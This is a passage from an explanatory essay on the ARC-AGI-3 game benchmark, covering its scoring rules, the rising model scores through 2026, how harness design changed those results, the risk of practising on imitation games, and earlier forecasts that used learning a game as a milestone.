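where a is the number of actions the program took and h is the number taken by the median person among those who completed the level on their first attempt. (The printed formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but the accompanying text gives 115 per cent as the most a level can score.) Later levels count for more, with level 1 having a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The game's score is the weighted average, and the total is the average over all games.

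Take an imaginary game with three levels, although real ones have at least six.

| Level | Median person's actions | Program's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (1.56 before the limit) | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 3 |

The game's score is (1.15 + 0.50 + 1.92) / 6, or about 60 per cent. If the program had stopped after level 2, it would have scored 27.5 per cent. Another rule prevents a program from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. A program that completes only two of the three levels can score at most (1 + 2) / 6, or 50 per cent.

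These scores are easy to misread. The program in the table finished the whole game with only 40 per cent more actions than the median player, yet it lost 40 points. A program would score 25 per cent if it completed every level of every game in twice as many actions as people, or if it completed a quarter of the games in as many actions as people and none of the rest.

"Human level" also refers only to people who succeeded, because the median h leaves out everyone who got stuck. A program that gets stuck scores zero for that game level, and an average person scored the same way gets well below 100. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester at about 48 per cent on the public games.

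### The results in 2026

At the launch in March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.5 per cent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the later models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also stayed below 1 per cent. Scores then rose very quickly.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
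| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the adapted one uses features that a company provides for its own models. Fable 5.2's score on the standard harness was reported as 79 per cent in November. The higher figure comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the results the foundation released on 4 December.

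ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. It turned each game into a short list of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play. More thinking also made it cheaper to run on the standard harness, because it needed fewer moves and so fewer calls to the model. It scored 38.6 per cent for about 48,000 dollars at medium effort and 62.7 per cent for about 26,000 dollars at maximum effort.

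The foundation also runs a competition in which winning programs must be open source and run offline, so they can't call a company's largest models over the internet. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part in December with 72.56 per cent, and nobody claimed the 700,000-dollar grand prize. The group had also won a small preview competition in August 2025, scoring 12.58 per cent on three hidden games with a network trained by reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen. By June 2026 it had moved to a small language model that plays by writing and running code, which won the mid-year prize announced by ARC Prize (2026). The preview score isn't comparable with the later one, but the group's move from learning by repeated play to a model that could already program is notable.

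### What the harness changed

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8 per cent in July puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model also lost its early discoveries.

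A person in this position would forget what they had been thinking after every key press and have to work out the game again from a list of moves. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning, and summarised old material instead of dropping it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding a fault in the test, but ARC Prize's later results support the company's explanation. The adapted harness, which makes much the same changes, raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 48.

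ARC Prize had a good reason for keeping the harness plain. A programmer who knows the games can write advice or tools into a harness, and the score then partly measures the programmer. In one early test, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one public game and left it at 0 on another. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper presents this as clear evidence that such help doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games. The evidence is weaker than that, because the game where the harness didn't help, BP35, may simply have been too hard for the model. Only two of 14 people finished it.

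This concern applies much less to letting a model remember its own thoughts. OpenAI uses the same settings in its ordinary products, and the settings contain nothing about ARC-AGI-3. The standard harness is still useful for comparing different companies' models under the same conditions. The adapted harness is fairer for comparing models with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

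*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness that makes a model work like a physicist. The model decides which shapes on the screen are objects, writes the game's rules as a program, and checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far. If a prediction fails, it revises the program. It then plans its moves by running the program instead of the game. Schema scored 99 per cent on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol.

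These scores are somewhat inflated because the public games are the easier ones. When a game's score was below 80, Zeng and colleagues also reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, whereas people had one attempt. The increase is still far too large to come from second attempts alone. Another harness, from NVIDIA (2026), raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 per cent to 100.

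Schema closely resembles EMPA, but EMPA could consider only rules expressible in its designers' vocabulary. Schema uses a language model, which can write almost any rule as code, so its designers didn't need to anticipate what kinds of rule a game might have. They did supply the method of writing down a theory and testing it. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra was turning games into explicit rules on a harness that contained no instruction to do so. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper had predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would become part of the models, as happened with written step-by-step reasoning.

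### What a perfect score establishes

People learned Frostbite from less play than programs did, but they no longer have that advantage, at least in these games. GPT-6 Astra typically needs fewer actions to finish a level it has never seen than the median successful human player does. The same network plays every game, so the usual complaint about narrow skill doesn't apply.

The most common objection is that the models were trained extensively before the test. The score doesn't account for this because it compares only actions, whereas Chollet's formula divides by both prior knowledge and experience. But the formula's term for prior knowledge, P, counts only knowledge that helps with the task. Having read cookery books, for example, would barely lower a model's result under the formula when it plays a game about coloured squares. The size of the training data therefore matters less than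 whether it contained anything much like these games.

A model may have practised for the test before taking it. A company could have a model generate thousands of similar games, solve them, and train on the solutions. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Gemini 3 on them, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. After March 2026, anyone could study the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. If a model had practised on thousands of imitations, its few actions in the real test would follow long training, as a chess player's first game in a new tournament does. The designers reduced this risk by making the private games unlike the public ones, but they couldn't remove it.

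People also bring a lifetime of experience, and nobody has measured prior knowledge (P) for either side. The test can therefore show that the best models now use their prior knowledge and a little play at least as effectively as people do, but not that they would still do so if both started with the same knowledge.

Humans and models also differ in cost. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 per cent cost 18,817 dollars for 55 games, or about 340 dollars a game. The human testers earned 115 to 140 dollars for a session of about nine games, plus the bonuses, so even a finished game cost at most about 21 dollars. The scoring also ignores planning. A model can write a simulator of the game and try out a thousand plans in it, but only the moves it finally makes count towards the score. This returns to the dispute about imagined play. Byrnes would want to count those plans, but the formula I = GD / (P +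 E) leaves them out, and Chollet mentions efficiency in computing, time and energy only as further measures that someone could add. The price of running a model tends to fall quickly, though, so an argument that depends on 340 dollars a game may soon be out of date.

The games themselves are a more lasting limitation. They don't advance until the player acts, so they need no quick reactions, and people finish each one in a few minutes. The designers chose this to test reasoning rather than reflexes. A perfect score therefore wouldn't show how well a model would cope with a joystick that responds late, or whether it could keep improving at one game for ten years.

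The foundation defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Against that standard, 135 puzzle games are a small sample. The foundation is now preparing ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, to test whether models can come up with new ideas. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper said from the start that the tests would have to change as models improved, though critics may call this moving the goalposts. The failure in March was good evidence that models lacked a general ability to learn new tasks, because the games were easy for people. Success is weaker evidence that they have this ability, because models that pass one test may still fail at other tasks people find easy.

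### A broader sample of games

AI GameStore, the collection of browser games on which leading models did badly in February, tests breadth with adaptations of games that people already play for fun. Players can therefore use what they know about cars, fruit or gravity. ARC-AGI-3 removes such knowledge to make the comparison cleaner, but AI GameStore keeps it because coping with human games is part of what people's intelligence is for.

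Each approach has a weakness. A model may have read about the popular game behind one of AI GameStore's versions, which is much less likely with a private ARC-AGI-3 game. But a model could do well on ARC-AGI-3 by being excellent at abstract grids, even if it were poor at everything else. It helps that scores on both tests rose sharply during 2026, and that the best agents also beat the average student on Learn2Play Bench. If ARC-AGI-3 scores had risen only because companies trained on imitations of it, we wouldn't expect scores on such different games to improve at about the same time.

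None of these collections includes full-size commercial games. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* describes a tougher test proposed by the computer scientist Julian Togelius and his colleagues. A single model would have to win the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without prior training on any of them, in roughly the time a person needs. They argue that a big adventure game is hard partly because the goal is vague. In the western *Red Dead Redemption*, a player has missions to complete, but what counts as winning is much less clear.

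They also wrote that a language model facing a game it has not seen will almost certainly fail. That was true of ARC-AGI-3 in March but no longer true by September. In another counterexample, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomly generated challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the model probably knew a lot about the game's predecessor, and the game waits for the player's move. The full challenge of 100 games, many of which don't wait for the player, is much harder, and results so far fall far short of it.

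### Games as milestones in forecasts

Researchers had already used the speed of learning a game as a milestone on the way to human-level AI. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* about when 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. One task was to beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play. Another was to play a randomly chosen computer game as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes.

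An earlier survey in the series, from 2016, included a milestone even more relevant to AlphaZero. Respondents estimated when a program would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played, with 50,000 as the suggested total for Lee Sedol. A year later, AlphaZero trained on about 420 times that many.

These milestones were well chosen, because programs can't reach them through unlimited practice. It is less clear whether programs have reached them. On Atari, EfficientZero V2 has come closest. It beat the human score in 15 of 26 games, but it played for nearly two hours, and the human score came from a professional tester rather than a novice. Programs are closer to the ten-minute milestone. People spend about that long on an ARC-AGI-3 game, and GPT-6 Astra beats first-time players at nearly every level. But a randomly chosen computer game would often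 keep running while the model thought, and the milestone limits time, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count.

The forecasts were less accurate about the order of events. Grace and colleagues list the tasks that researchers expected to take more than ten years, and no game is among them. The longest forecast, 27 years, was for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, after three years. Researchers had expected models to learn a new game in ten minutes long before they could solve such a problem, but nobody has yet shown that a model can do this for ordinary computer games.
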